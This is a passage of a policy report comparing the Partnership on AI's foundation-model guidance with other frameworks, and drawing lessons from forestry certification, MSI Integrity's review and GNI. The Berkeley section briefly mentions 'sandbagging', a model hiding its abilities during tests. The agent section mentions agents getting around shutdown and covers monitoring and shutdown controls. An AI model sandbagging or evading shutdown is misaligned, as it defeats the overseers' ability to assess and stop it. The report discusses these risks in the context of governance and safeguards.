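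The company can also change its thresholds. In February, a model reached one of them if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in such work, for weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19. The new threshold includes less destructive weapons but probably requires more help from the model, so it is hard to say whether it is stricter overall.

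In the same February 2026 revision, Anthropic adopted something that PAI has never asked for. It promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, and outside review of any report that covers highly capable models and has important information redacted. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish any criticism, including of Anthropic's conduct during the review. PAI leaves public reporting on outside tests to the provider.

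PAI never asked for an unconditional pause, but it did ask providers to pay data workers a living wage. A company can't remove that request from PAI's guidance, though it can ignore it without telling anyone. When Anthropic dropped its promise of an unconditional pause, it published the new policy with a log of changes, and journalists reported it. If a provider stopped paying its data workers a living wage, it would have no text to amend, and the workers might be the only people who noticed. Company frameworks now also have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a developer covered by the law has to change the published text before it can abandon a promise.

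## What other deployment guidance has been written with outside input?

University researchers, advocacy groups and a benchmarking consortium have all produced alternatives to the guidance from the Partnership on AI (PAI) since 2023, some with a lot of help from developers and some with none. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also drew on outside comments, but it is meant to help companies comply with a law. The text most like PAI's comes from the University of California, Berkeley.

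### The Berkeley profile

A risk-management "profile" adapts a general framework to one kind of technology or industry. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its first profile for large AI models in 2023. The current version, V1.1, is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It adapts the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

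NIST divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" identifies risks in context, "Measure" rates how trustworthy a system is, and "Manage" covers decisions about which risks to reduce, avoid or accept. The Berkeley researchers add advice on foundation models under NIST's numbered subheadings, so a company that already uses the framework knows where each piece belongs. They treat nine steps as the minimum:

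| NIST function | Minimum steps |
|---|---|
| Govern | Take on the risk work that the company can do, or can do much better than others in the value chain; report risks to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities |
| Map | Identify foreseeable uses and misuses; look for possible catastrophic impacts; set thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Measure | Red-team the model; track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet |
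| Manage | Revisit all these steps before each major decision to proceed; apply controls such as independent audits and staged release |

The thresholds are the biggest difference from PAI's baseline. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's advice that when risks are unacceptable, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the developer can manage them. The developer still sets its own threshold and could choose a very lenient one, but it has to choose before its next large investment, knowing that crossing the threshold means stopping.

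The profile also covers more situations, including models that a company never plans to release, which PAI covers in less detail. It tells developers to estimate the environmental impact of training and to review threats to human rights, so one document can evidently include both thresholds and these broader concerns.

Barrett and colleagues describe their method as a multi-stakeholder process. They held workshops and interviews, posted public drafts, and took comments from developers of large models, academia, government and civil society. But eight researchers wrote the text and decided how to handle the comments, so the profile is academic guidance with outside input. One advantage of this arrangement is that a company could object to a sentence but not block it. The grant-makers Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work.

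The profile and the PAI guidance share some contributors. Anthony Barrett, the profile's first author, was in PAI's working group, and two other members of that group, Markus Anderljung and Yolanda Lannquist, commented on drafts of the profile. So at least three of the five people from outside institutes who worked on PAI's text also contributed to Berkeley's. Both texts also use the phrase "in effect" in their warnings that a developer can't decommission systems built on weights it has released. Where the two agree, they shouldn't be counted as two groups reaching the same conclusion independently.

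Version 1.1 was the first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. The researchers added material on "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during a test, and on job disruption and protecting model weights. They also checked the guidance by applying it retrospectively to existing foundation models, but a trial by the profile's own writers isn't the same as use by a developer. The team doesn't seem to have expected voluntary use to be enough, since its members called in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* for governments to make such standards mandatory and give regulators the resources to enforce them.

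### What experts agreed on in 2023

Around the time of PAI's first workshop on its guidance, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), including Anderljung, ran a survey on what "AGI labs" should do. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs.

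*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 51 experts, out of 92 invited. Its comparison of sectors included 25 people from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society. Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement, and 98% agreed with assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits of models, restricting unsafe uses and red-teaming. PAI's list for frontier models with restricted access has close equivalents of all five.

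The lab employees agreed with the statements more than the others did, with an average of 1.54 against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. It would be easy to conclude that developers are keener on safety rules than their critics, but the pattern varies with the subject:

| Statement | Everyone | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
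| Let other labs scrutinise a lab's work | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify affected parties before deployment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Lab staff were more comfortable with scrutiny from researchers and from each other than with telling a government what they were about to release. They were also less supportive than the rest of pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). None of these differences on single statements is statistically significant, and with groups this small they could easily be noise.

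Schuett and colleagues admit that the abstract wording probably raised the level of agreement. It is easier to support "third-party model audits" in general than a specific proposal for how long the auditors get and who can publish the results. The researchers also expect that they favoured people they knew when choosing whom to invite. Still, the support for pausing is awkward for PAI. Even lab staff were closer to agreeing strongly than to being neutral, but five months later PAI let each company decide when a model should not be released. The respondents answered anonymously as individuals, though, and their employers might never have signed the same statement. The researchers hoped their findings would inform the work of PAI and Berkeley, both of which they name.

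### Proposals written without developers

In August 2023, three American advocacy groups proposed rules that developers would probably not have agreed to. Accountable Tech wrote the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) with the AI Now Institute and EPIC as an "antidote to self-regulation". According to Accountable Tech's *August 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023), the groups wanted governments to enforce existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition, and to clarify the limits of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. They also wanted governments to ban some uses, such as facial recognition for mass surveillance and fully automated hiring. They wanted companies, not their critics, to bear the burden of proof about their systems.

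Access Now wanted the same ban on facial recognition before it left PAI. The AI Now Institute is still on PAI's partner list, so an advocacy group can call for bans under its own name while belonging to a body that does not call for them.

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes manufacturers of high-risk medical devices show that a device is safe and effective before they can sell it. Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons* describes the paper as a proposal to apply the FDA's principles for such devices to foundation models. If outside evaluators found a dangerous capability, PAI's guidance would leave the response to the provider, but under an FDA-style system a regulator could refuse to let the provider sell the model.

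Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had been in PAI's working group, and the paper came out less than two months after PAI's guidance. The contrast may show that an institute asks for less when it writes with companies. It may also reflect that PAI was writing voluntary advice and could not create a regulator, although PAI could have advised companies to accept an outside body's decision voluntarily and did not.

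Civil-society groups disagree about how far to take the comparison with medicine. AI Now Institute (2024) argued that the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, where a regulator can test whether a product does its job safely. A base model has so many possible uses that nobody could identify all the harms in advance. For base models, the institute suggested looking at how financial regulators handle system-wide risks, and wanted at least a legal duty to document the models and their training data. A regulator could check a hospital tool that drafts discharge notes far more easily than the language model underneath it. This difficulty is a strong objection to approving foundation models like medical devices, but it is a weaker objection for a few specific dangers, such as help with making weapons, which testers can look for before release.

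Neither proposal gives developers immediate practical guidance, because both depend mainly on government action. Former US president Barack Obama included the Zero Trust framework in a public reading list on AI, according to EPIC (2023). By July 2024, the prospects for new law were poor. The AI Now Institute wrote in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that enforcement of any kind before products reach the market "seems like a distant prospect".

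### Mixed authorship applied to tests

A working group at MLCommons, a consortium known for measuring how fast AI systems run, wrote a test rather than advice. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) describes the group's members as industry experts, academics, policy and standards specialists, and civil-society advocates. The test sends a model prompts about various hazards and assesses the responses.

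*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes the first version, from April 2024. It lists 13 categories of hazard but has tests for only seven, and covers only adults chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, including typical, malicious and vulnerable users. In December, MLCommons released version 1.0, called AILuminate, with 12 categories, including child sexual exploitation, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, and bad medical or legal advice. It grades the safety of the most widely used language models, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

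Companies that build models help to build MLCommons's test, though MLCommons calls its analysis independent. Google Research's *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* describes Google's contribution of technical expertise and several datasets, one of them internal. The data probably improves the test, since good examples of bias in many languages are expensive to collect. But Google also has models to be tested, so it knows part of the material in advance and has some say in what counts as a hazard.

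In October 2024, Partnership on AI (PAI) and MLCommons held an online workshop for practitioners and policy analysts. They discussed the state of evaluations for general-purpose AI and the obstacles to adopting them, according to PAI's *AI Safety in Practice*. PAI tells providers to evaluate their models but doesn't require a particular test, and MLCommons supplies a common one, though companies don't have to act on a bad grade. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could still refuse to buy the one with the lower grade, which may put more pressure on a provider than a recommendation would.

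### Guidance for AI agents

In 2026, mixed groups and universities turned to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Berkeley researchers had held back on agents in January 2025 because, Barrett and colleagues wrote, they knew too little about agents in practice to offer much usable advice. They published a separate profile for agents in February 2026.

PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), an article in the advertising trade press, describes a 67-page framework for AI agents. The framework defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person controls the system directly, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at the top two levels need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to their role. The researchers also advise developers to prevent agents from getting around a shutdown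 and to keep a manual shutdown method as a last resort.

Some of these safeguards create new problems. Comprehensive logs can amount to continuous surveillance of the people an agent works with, so the researchers advise companies to record only what they need for safety, security and accountability, and to encrypt those records. Human review is also difficult when an agent acts faster than people can read. The profile therefore recommends that software monitor routine actions, people review unusual or high-stakes ones, and a senior committee handle the most critical. This works only if the software recognises unusual actions, and the researchers concede that many ways of measuring such risks are underdeveloped.

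Singapore's government organised the broadest effort so far. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda and has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Government institutes and advocacy groups also took part, as did Rebecca Finlay and Madhulika Srikumar of PAI.

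Several of the companion report's ten principles fill the gaps in PAI's guidance on models that use computers. Least privilege, for example, would let an agent filling in a month of expense claims open the receipts folder and the claims form but not the payroll system, and would end that access when the task was done. Human oversight would require the agent to get approval for an unusually large claim. Interruptibility would let the employer stop the agent halfway and reverse what it had done.

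Bengio and colleagues also assign responsibilities. For least privilege, the agent's developer limits permissions to the current task, the company deploying the agent decides which actions need fresh approval, and the cloud platform supplies an isolated environment. Where responsibilities overlap, whoever controls the product has to enforce the isolation. PAI's 2024 table of safeguards for open models had no such rule for deciding who should act first.

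The method limits how far the principles can go. The writers looked for practices that several developers had adopted, or that several governments or expert bodies had recommended, and treated this as a sign of convergence. A good idea that nobody has tried is therefore unlikely to qualify. Much of the evidence also comes from developers' own documents, which describe how a safeguard should work but not how often it fails. The writers call their findings "exploratory". They published them in July 2026, so it is too early to look for users.

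### Developers' involvement and the strength of the demands

The table below compares the main texts with PAI's guidance, ordered from least to most developer involvement. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Text | Developers' part | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Trust framework, from Accountable Tech and partners | None | Very high: legal bans, burden of proof on companies |
| *Safe before sale*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute | None in the writing | Very high: FDA-style approval before sale |
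| Berkeley profile, from Barrett and colleagues | Small: workshops and comments | High: thresholds and stopping, but the developer sets the threshold |
| Expert survey by Schuett and colleagues | About half the respondents | High but vague: includes pausing |
| PAI guidance | Eight of 15 in the working group | Moderate: minimum practices, but the developer decides on release |
| Agent principles from Bengio and colleagues | Large: contributors and source documents | Moderate: detailed controls, offered as exploratory |
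| AILuminate, from MLCommons | Large: working group and data | Low: a grade, with no required response |

The demands generally weaken as developers do more of the writing. But company safety frameworks, which developers write alone, often include conditions for stopping, and PAI's guidance has none of its own. The number of developers involved may therefore matter less than the need for all of them to agree. One company can promise to stop at a point it has chosen and change the promise later, while seven companies in a working group would all have to accept the same point, along with the group's other members.

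The two most demanding texts are addressed to governments, and a developer can't adopt a ban or an approval system by itself. Of the texts that a company could follow now, the Berkeley profile is the strictest about when to stop. Its writers consulted developers but didn't need their consent. It is probably the better choice for a provider that wants a firmer rule than PAI's, although PAI gives more specific advice on the pay and treatment of data workers.

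## What does experience in other industries show about mixed authorship?

Companies, charities and campaigners have written voluntary rules together since the early 1990s, for products such as timber, coffee, clothes and palm oil. Guidance on AI models is only a few years old, so these older schemes are the best evidence on what mixed authorship achieves in the long run. In forestry, a scheme that campaigners helped to found had costlier rules than one that the industry founded. But across industries, schemes with mixed governance have a poor record of catching companies that break the rules.

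### Who had a say, and whether the rules work

Researchers usually call these schemes multistakeholder initiatives. Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, judge them by two tests that political scientists first applied to governments. Input legitimacy depends on how a body makes its rules, including who has a say, and output legitimacy depends on whether the rules solve the problem. If growers, pickers and shops wrote a coffee label's rules together but no roaster signed up, the label would have input legitimacy but not output legitimacy. If roasters wrote the rules alone and child labour then disappeared from their suppliers' farms, it would have only output legitimacy.

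Mena and Palazzo divide the two tests into seven criteria:

| Test | Criterion | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Inclusion | Do the people whom the rules affect take part? |
| Input | Procedural fairness | Can they influence the decision once they are in the room? |
| Input | Consensual orientation | Will members change their position when they hear a good argument? |
| Input | Transparency | Can outsiders see how the body reached its decisions? |
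| Output | Coverage | How many of the relevant companies do the rules bind? |
| Output | Efficacy | Would the rules solve the problem if companies followed them? |
| Output | Enforcement | Does anyone check, and penalise companies that don't comply? |

By these criteria, the guidance from the Partnership on AI (PAI) does moderately well on inclusion but has no enforcement, and outsiders know too little about the drafting to judge its procedural fairness.

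The two tests can also conflict. In the 1990s, companies, charities, unions and universities tried to agree on a code of conduct for the Fair Labor Association, which works on conditions in clothing factories. They could not agree on living wages or on freedom of association in China, and the unions and some charities left. Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues describe a similar tension in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, since a wider range of members brings a wider range of interests. PAI's group did include a living wage for data workers, which was perhaps easier to agree on because no company would have to prove that it paid one.

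### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

The most critical overview of these schemes is MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began in 2010 as a Harvard Law School project, studied 40 international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights, including Fairtrade, the Rainforest Alliance and the main forestry schemes. According to its *Not Fit-for-Purpose Press Kit FAQ*, staff interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and observed meetings. They also had experts review their conclusions and invited each initiative to check the data about itself.

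MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had failed as a way of holding companies accountable for abuses, but it thought they were useful places for companies and campaigners to learn, experiment and build trust.

Part of the problem is who governs these initiatives. Among those that disclose this, 98% include both industry and civil society, but only 13% include people from affected groups, such as farm workers, and none gives those people a majority. The initiatives rely on charities to keep companies in check, but charities have less money and time and generally need company votes to pass a reform, so whoever prefers the existing rules has an advantage.

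Inspections were often weak. Most of the initiatives don't require unannounced audits. MSI Integrity compared the ten oldest initiatives with the ten newest and found that none had procedures for all the difficulties a worker might face in speaking up, such as reprisals or an inspector who doesn't speak the local language. In Pakistan, Social Accountability International certified a garment factory as safe three weeks before a fire there killed nearly 300 workers.

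People who were harmed also had little chance of redress. Almost a third of the initiatives had no complaints procedure, and only three required the injured person's input when choosing a remedy. Companies could withdraw if they didn't want to fix an abuse.

MSI Integrity also found little evidence that the schemes benefited the people they were meant to protect. Only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on those people in the previous five years. Many instead cited the number of factories they had audited.

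### Replies to the review

Two replies accept much of this but dispute the conclusion. One is *Response to MSI Integrity report* by ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards with an obvious interest in defending them. ISEAL agreed that voluntary standards can't replace regulation, but thought MSI Integrity should have distinguished more between good and bad schemes. It pointed to a website with more than 700 studies of sustainability standards and similar mechanisms, and said the evidence shows that standards can prevent the worst practices, raise small farmers' profits and conserve tree cover. It also conceded that standards alone can do only so much about complex issues such as human rights.

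The other reply comes from Bennett Freeman, who helped to start or govern four of the initiatives. In Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, he argues that they were only ever a first step. Their founders wanted to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and to set a minimum that laws could later build on. He also points out that it is hard to prove an abuse would have happened without an initiative, but he accepts that all four had flaws, including a lack of trade unions in the governance of the Fair Labor Association.

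Freeman's first point is fair, but MSI Integrity objects partly because governments and shoppers treat the schemes as more than a first step. His second point is a problem for both sides. A factory fire shows that an audit failed, but not whether factories without audits are worse. All 40 initiatives in the review have mixed governance, so it can't show whether companies would have done better or worse writing the rules alone. ISEAL thinks they would do worse, and warns that companies are increasingly designing their own standards with less oversight. Forestry allows a more direct comparison.

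### Two forestry schemes and their rules

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) both certify forests and label wood products. FSC dates from 1993, the year after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to reach a global agreement on forestry. Its founders were a mix of companies, environmentalists and social campaigners, according to *Comparing Forest Certification Standards in the U.S., Part I*. The American Forest and Paper Association, a trade body, created SFI as a code of conduct for its members and later handed control to an independent board.

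FSC's highest authority is an assembly of all its members. Environmental, social and economic interests each have a third of the votes, and each third is divided equally between richer and poorer countries. When Mena and Palazzo compared the schemes, SFI had an 18-person board representing the same three interests. Both bodies now look mixed, and MSI Integrity counted both among its 40 initiatives. The comparison is therefore between FSC, which was mixed from the start, and SFI, which became mixed later.

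Experts have disagreed about how much the schemes differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs*, a report for US lawmakers, describes the two as "very similar in many regards". Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, found that such disagreements often come from measuring different things. They distinguished a scheme's scope (the subjects it covers), prescriptiveness (how far it sets mandatory requirements on those subjects) and performance levels (how demanding the requirements are). They compared SFI and the US version of FSC on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016.

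The scope was very similar and hardly changed. But SFI often used similar language to FSC without the costlier mandatory thresholds, as these examples show:

| Issue | FSC in the US | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written policy that commits to respecting their rights |
| Old-growth forest | Map and conserve it, and restore some where it would naturally occur | Support programmes for conserving it |
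| Turning forest into something else | Prohibited, with narrow exceptions for long-term conservation | No specific policy |
| Public reporting and consultation | Required on public and private land | Required on public land |
| Wages | Written commitment to follow the law | Train staff on wage rules |

A landowner could follow SFI's provision on old growth by contributing to a conservation programme, while FSC would require work in the landowner's own forest. An undated opinion piece in BuildingGreen that favours FSC put the average area a company may clear at once at about 40 acres under FSC and 120 under SFI. Campaigners didn't win everything, since neither scheme requires wages above the legal requirement (last row).

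### Which scheme grew faster, and what changed in the forests

FSC has stricter rules than SFI and has grown more slowly. At the start of 2011, FSC covered 131 million hectares and SFI 72 million, according to Mena and Palazzo. FSC's latest annual report (2026) gives 171 million hectares, about 31% more. SFI has roughly doubled over a similar period, though its own figures vary. Its *Sustainability Leader* (2025) gives 147 million hectares in the US and Canada, while an SFI scorecard for the same year puts the figure at 140 million.

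SFI's rules are cheaper to follow, which probably helped, although FSC works in many countries where certification is harder to set up. This suggests that fewer companies might adopt strict AI guidance written with outsiders than easier guidance from industry, even if everyone agreed that the stricter text was better.

Hectares also measure only how many landowners signed up. Mena and Palazzo cite a 2008 survey of both schemes in North America, which found that FSC led to more social changes, such as consulting local communities, and more environmental ones, while SFI brought more improvements in management and economics. These changes in how forestry companies work fit the written rules, but it is harder to show that the forests are healthier. MSI Integrity describes outside research on forestry and farming schemes as mixed and inconclusive, which is less encouraging than ISEAL's summary.

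Forestry gives fairly good evidence that authorship affects what the rules require, some evidence that it affects what companies do, and only weak evidence that it affects the final result.

### How rivalry changed the schemes

At first, SFI companies monitored themselves and sent their reports privately to the trade association. After heavy criticism from Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network, SFI began to accredit independent certifiers, and from 2010 its standard required companies to publish their audit results. Mena and Palazzo judged that SFI then nearly matched FSC on openness and willingness to listen, but that this had taken about ten years. Outside monitoring was still optional in 2012.

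Buyers probably mattered as much as campaigners, since a sawmill owner can ignore a critical pamphlet more easily than a question from a large customer. Judge-Lord and colleagues attribute the power of both schemes to customers who want wood that meets certain requirements, and Mena and Palazzo name IKEA and Home Depot among the companies certified under FSC. Home Depot and both schemes also paid for the nonprofit Meridian Institute's *Comparative Analysis of the Forest Stewardship Council and Sustainable Forestry Initiative*, which concluded that SFI might not address the full range of environmental and social concerns.

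Both schemes became more prescriptive between 2008 and 2016, so the competition didn't lead to a race to the bottom. FSC did so faster, which widened the gap between them. The requirements FSC added were more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's additions may have benefited them. It isn't certain that the schemes were responding to each other. Both began to cover carbon emissions in 2010, for example, but Judge-Lord and colleagues note that some third influence could explain this.

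Some campaigners said that FSC did too little to include indigenous communities, and the Rainforest Foundation complained in 2002 that FSC's certifiers were unreliable. FSC adjusted its procedures in response, so even a scheme with good input legitimacy needed outside pressure to keep improving.

### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the nearest equivalent in technology, and the only technology scheme among MSI Integrity's 40. Companies, human rights groups, investors and academics founded it between 2006 and 2008 to respond to government demands for censorship or users' data. Its members agree on principles for protecting free expression and privacy, and the companies must show how they apply them. Independent assessors review each company's practices, and representatives of all four groups then consider whether it complies.

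This goes much further than PAI, where a company never has to show anyone what it has done. If a government ordered a GNI member to hand over a journalist's messages, the company would know that human rights groups might later ask how it had responded.

However, Freeman, writing for the Harvard Human Rights Clinic, says that people think GNI promotes free expression and privacy online in general, when its assessments concentrate on government demands. They don't cover how companies moderate content or use customers' data for their own purposes. Freeman sat on GNI's board until 2020, so he had little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

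GNI's narrow focus probably made agreement easier. When a government demands private messages, a company and a human rights group may both want to refuse, and the company gains allies by joining. PAI asks companies to limit their own products, so the two sides have less in common. GNI therefore shows that technology companies will accept outside assessment in an area where it also helps them. It does not show that they would accept it for decisions about releasing their most valuable models.

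Even GNI lost an important member when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, resigned in October 2013 after leaks about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. EFF said it could no longer sign joint statements because the law barred GNI's companies from telling other members what the US government had required of them. Access Now, by contrast, left PAI because it thought companies weren't listening. AI developers also withhold information about security flaws and unreleased models from the charities they work with, and legal or commercial limits on what they can disclose could lead to resignations like EFF's.

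GNI has since turned to AI governance, and in July 2026 it helped convene a meeting on the subject in Geneva (Global Network Initiative, *Report Launch*, 2026). Of the 180 people there, 70 came from civil society and 17 from industry. Participants agreed that international bodies had created places to talk but had yet to show how people's contributions affect decisions.

### Who trusts a label?

Companies would have a commercial reason to accept outside authors if people trusted a label more because its sponsor was independent, but this assumes that people know who the sponsor is. FSC and SFI both describe themselves as independent and not for profit, so a shopper comparing two packs of paper would learn little from either description. MSI Integrity found that more than three-quarters of the schemes in its database use "sustainable", "fair", "equitable" or "responsible" in their names or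 missions. It thinks few policymakers or consumers have the time or expertise to find out what the standards cover.

Campaigners look at who sponsors a certification scheme. In 2013, ForestEthics and Greenpeace filed a complaint about SFI with the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. *SFI “Greenwashing” Complaint Filed with Federal Trade Commission* (2013), a post on the blog Forest Policy Pub, noted that the timber industry had established SFI. Mena and Palazzo reported that researchers generally considered FSC the most credible scheme in forestry, with support from WWF, and regarded SFI as a credible competitor at least in the US.

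SFI's growth suggests that its origins didn't put off many landowners or their customers, although they may have cared more about price and supply than trust. Campaigners' opinions and certified hectares are both indirect evidence of what shoppers believe. A trusted sponsor can still mislead people. *Beyond Black and White* (2024) warns that research on these schemes may neglect the moral side of legitimacy. A shopper's trust in a label means little if the farm behind it pays workers almost nothing. According to MSI Integrity, Fairtrade International and the Rainforest Alliance certified tea as slavery-free in 2019 although it came from Sri Lankan plantations that paid some workers as little as 14 US cents a day.

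### Which lessons apply to AI guidance

SFI may be a better model than FSC for predicting what happens to PAI. PAI, like SFI, has its roots in the industry it advises, whereas campaigners who wanted to change an industry helped to found FSC. SFI's history is fairly encouraging, because it shows that a body with industry origins can become more open and more demanding. But SFI had a stricter rival with its own label, customers who compared the two, and campaigners who kept complaining. PAI has critics, but no rival label and no customers who ask for compliance.

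Mixed authorship also seems to affect rules differently in AI. In forestry, the scheme that campaigners helped to found had the more specific rules, whereas AI companies are more specific than PAI about dangerous capabilities. Certification may explain part of this. FSC had to write rules that an auditor could check before awarding a label, while PAI has never needed to, so it can tell companies to adapt their plans "accordingly". If PAI offered a certificate, it would have to decide how much access an outside tester needs and what a bad result means, and its company members might resist those decisions much more than they resisted the current text.

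Foundation models would be hard to audit reliably. A forester can measure a clearing, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model would help someone make a weapon. MSI Integrity's examples show that inspectors can miss abuses even in factories, where they know what to look for. A certificate based on weak tests could make an unsafe model look safe, and PAI's guidance at least avoids giving that false assurance.

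Pay is easier to check than model safety, though, since an auditor could compare data workers' pay with the local living wage. MSI Integrity found that only one of eight prominent supply-chain schemes required a living wage by a fixed date, so PAI's baseline is already more demanding on paper than most of them. PAI could audit pay first and leave model safety until the tests improve.

The pressure to accept such an audit would have to come from outside PAI. Governments have sometimes applied such pressure for other voluntary standards. Denmark and Sweden, for example, required state-owned companies to report under the principles of the Global Reporting Initiative, a mixed body that writes guidelines for sustainability reports. Large customers could also apply pressure without a new law. A hospital group choosing a language model could ask each provider for evidence of what it pays the people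 who label its data, much as a furniture chain asks where its timber comes from.

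## Do regulators and courts give such guidance any weight?

Regulators and courts have so far given very little weight to the guidance from the Partnership on AI (PAI). An official catalogue lists it, and PAI reports that US agencies have cited its policy work. But PAI's timeline of achievements mentions no regulator adopting the guidance and no court relying on it. Lawmakers in California and New York have started to refer to voluntary texts in their AI laws, however, and their wording leaves some room for guidance from multistakeholder groups.

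### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Nobody can fine a company just for ignoring a voluntary guide, but the guide can gain legal force in several ways:

- A regulator recognises it and treats companies that follow it as complying with the law.
- A statute refers to it, by name or through a general phrase such as "international standards".
- A court accepts it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.
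- A contract requires a supplier to follow it.

A court can use guidance that no government has approved. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, and the provider had known about the fault for months without telling anyone. The patient's lawyer could point out that PAI's baseline for restricted-access models includes notifying regulators and partners of critical incidents. The provider could reply that the guidance is voluntary and that its rivals ignore it, and the court would decide how much weight to give each argument.

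A guide can also help the defendant. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts can already decide whether an outside body's safety standards define reasonable care. If the standards are meaningful, a company can argue that it met its duty by complying with them.

A court can find a company negligent even if it followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most owners hadn't fitted them. A demanding guide that few companies follow could therefore still help an injured person's case, and a company that fully followed a lax guide may still be liable. For the same reason, a court might give less weight to a guide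 that defendants wrote for themselves.

A city council could require its chatbot supplier, in their contract, to follow the PAI guidance, but it would have to specify the version, because the website and the 2024 checklists differ. It would also do better to name particular practices, such as giving staff a secure way to report safety problems, because a duty to adapt plans "accordingly" is so vague that a supplier could hardly breach it.

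### What the UK safety regulator counts as good practice

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace-safety regulator, has explained how it chooses between guidance documents of this kind. It doesn't regulate foundation models, but few regulators have described the process so clearly. The law it enforces often requires companies to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", so inspectors need a way to judge whether a company has done enough.

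HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a company applies them properly to a relevant case. HSE distinguishes this from "best practice", which usually means doing more than the law requires. PAI's baseline practices, rather than its recommended practices, would therefore be the natural candidates for recognition.

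Approved Codes of Practice carry the most weight. If prosecutors prove that a company ignored a relevant part of one, the court will find the company at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE's own guidance also counts. HSE may also recognise guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and guidance agreed by a body "representing an industrial/occupational sector", such as a trade federation or a professional institution. It may recognise unwritten practice too, if it is well established in an industry.

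PAI doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups because its members come from several sectors. The Frontier Model Forum, as an industry body, could more easily claim to speak for one sector. HSE only lists sources it "may" recognise, so it could still accept guidance written by several sectors, but it chose its examples with trade bodies in mind.

HSE's criteria for judging a text don't mention its authors at all. The table applies them to the PAI guidance, with rough ratings.

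| HSE's criterion | How the PAI guidance compares | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Takes account of risks to individuals and society, and of public concerns | Covers misuse, data workers, human rights, jobs and the environment | Good |
| Takes account of costs and benefits | Recognises the benefits of open release, but doesn't cost each practice | Partial |
| Takes account of whether measures are feasible and how far they control the risk | Admits that outside auditing is an open challenge, but doesn't estimate how much each practice helps | Partial |
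| Makes the most of removing hazards, avoiding risk and engineering controls | Includes data filtering and built-in safety features, but companies decide when not to release | Weak |
| Minimises the need for procedures and protective equipment | Consists mostly of procedures, such as assessments, policies and reports | Poor |
| Defines its scope and when it is relevant | Sorts models by type and release, but the types overlap | Partial |
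| Can be clearly specified, for example in writing | Written and public, but in versions that disagree | Partial |

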